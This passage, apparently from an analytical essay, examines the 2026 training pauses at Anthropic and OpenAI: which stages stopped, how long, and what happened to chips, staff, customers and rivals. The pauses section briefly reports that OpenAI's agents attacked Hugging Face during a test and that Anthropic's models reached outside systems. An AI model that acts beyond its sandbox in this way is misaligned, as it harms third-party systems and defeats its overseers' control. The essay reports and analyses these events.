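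Before the order, Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay by a programmer who doubts the company's motives, reports that Amodei wrote in October that this delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals narrowed the gap without needing Anthropic's chips, while Anthropic had a finished model that it was not generally selling. Anthropic's own policy warns about this loss of position.

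Amodei has an interest in presenting the four-month delay of Mythos as a sacrifice. In his second pacing essay he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances left it no choice. The delay is still among the better documented examples, because the model existed and Anthropic could have sold it earlier.

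### The training pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached outside systems. Google and Meta later disclosed similar incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date.

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
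|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | September | Most training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date announced |
| Anthropic | November | Pre-training of its next base model | At least six weeks, to January |

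In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks. Companies can stop one stage and continue the other, so none of these pauses left their training clusters entirely idle.

Anthropic appears to have announced its pre-training delay twice. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a new base model for more than a month to protect its models against theft. In November, Amodei said publicly that pre-training would start in January instead of November. Tech Trenches treats the two as the same delay, probably correctly, because the purpose and length match. If they were separate, Anthropic postponed the run by about three months in total.

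#### Chips

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how it used its chips during a pause, including how much compute was left unused, how much moved to customers, or whether a cloud partner took any back. Anthropic has disclosed why and when it paused and how many staff it moved, and OpenAI has described which kinds of work it stopped.

The amount for Anthropic's six weeks was at most about $3 billion, if 66 per cent of its compute spending still went to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of the year. Its compute bill in the third quarter was about $9.9 billion, so that share came to about $6.5 billion a quarter. The true figure must be much lower, because most of that work continued. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and its researchers went on using Claude to write code.

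Some of the chips may not have been idle. A company that postpones a run can use the cluster to finish earlier work or serve customers, and Anthropic was short of capacity for customers. Security work may have taken up other chips. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic set up restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and engineers may have had to take machines out of service to move them there.

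Rivals probably got none of the chips. Under its contracts, Anthropic would have either kept control of them or paid for them anyway, and six weeks is less time than it needed to bring its first SpaceX machines into use. OpenAI's pause was even shorter, at two weeks. Microsoft said in October that demand exceeded its supply, just as it had before OpenAI's pauses. That is consistent with OpenAI having given up no capacity, but also with Microsoft having immediately found a new user for a small amount.

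#### Staff

According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to alignment, security and monitoring. In November it moved more than 100 others to this work, including some of its senior technical leaders. This is the best evidence that a pause can free up staff for safety work, as its supporters hope. These staff moved within Anthropic, whereas in November 2023 OpenAI's researchers were ready to leave together for Microsoft.

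These moves may slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks. A senior engineer who spends three months on security will not be working on the next model when its training resumes. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, which it would presumably have had to do eventually.

#### Customers and rivals

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that every week of restraint lets rivals release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic did release a better model, Claude Opus 5.5, during OpenAI's September pause. But no published figures show how many customers moved because of it, and Anthropic had already been growing faster than OpenAI since the spring.

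The comparison is also poor because it lacks an unaffected rival. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both restricting some of their reinforcement learning, while Google and Meta were dealing with incidents of their own. The pauses therefore resembled an uncoordinated industry slowdown more than a case where one lab stops and the others race on. If any chips did come free, the rivals most able to use them had their own reasons for caution.

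The pauses also did not affect most sales. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released new products on schedule throughout the autumn, while the delay affected a training run that outsiders could not see. Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models, and Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure. He argued that six weeks was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would halve that lead but reduce revenue very little until the next model was due.

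Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew the original starting date and that Anthropic will decide when the work is complete. The essay still argues that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A rule that Anthropic announced on 30 November is harder to verify. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

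### From a few weeks to a year

Most of the ways compute could reach a rival take longer than these pauses lasted. Clusters take months to hand over, and large customers such as the Pentagon take months to change models. We should therefore expect almost no compute to move during a six-week pause even if rivals would eventually take every chip, so the 2026 pauses can't show whether they would take all of the chips or none.

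How long people expect a restriction to last probably matters more than how long it has lasted so far. Anthropic gave a date in January, so its suppliers had no reason to look for another tenant, and its researchers had no reason to look for another job. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees thought the change was permanent, and within three days nearly all of them were prepared to leave. An indefinite government ban on training could start the same way. Researchers would begin to leave in the first week, while the chips stayed under contract for months. A partner that hired those researchers would be better placed to use the chips when they became available.

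The restrictions that do the most damage tend to end early, so the ones on record are mostly mild. OpenAI's board reversed itself when the consequences became clear, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions, and a judge suspended much of the federal action against Anthropic because of the harm it was doing. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The calm after past restrictions is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a year-long ban, and the pattern suggests that such a ban on one company would come under heavy pressure to end.

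Growth also hid Anthropic's losses. In 2026 it could replace almost any lost customer with another from the queue, and it always had a recent model to sell. During a one-year pause, it would eventually no longer have a recent model to sell, and new memory factories might be shortening the queue by then. Its losses could then rise quite suddenly, after months in which the pause seemed harmless.

Some findings depend less on how long the restriction lasted. A government order against two models made them unavailable to customers everywhere, including in the United States. Cloud partners honoured their contracts with a lab that the government had blacklisted. A lab that paused voluntarily kept its staff and assigned many of them to safety work. The same would be true at the start of a longer restriction, though that could change in later months.

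Anthropic's accounts for the last quarter of 2026 may give the first measurement of how paused chips are used. In the first half of the year, 34 per cent of its computing served customers, including free users. If that share rose sharply while the total computing bill stayed on trend, the company probably moved training chips to serving customers. If the share stayed the same, the chips either went to other research or stood idle, and the accounts would not show which. The new models of 9 November would have raised the share somewhat anyway, so a small increase would be weak evidence that chips were moved.
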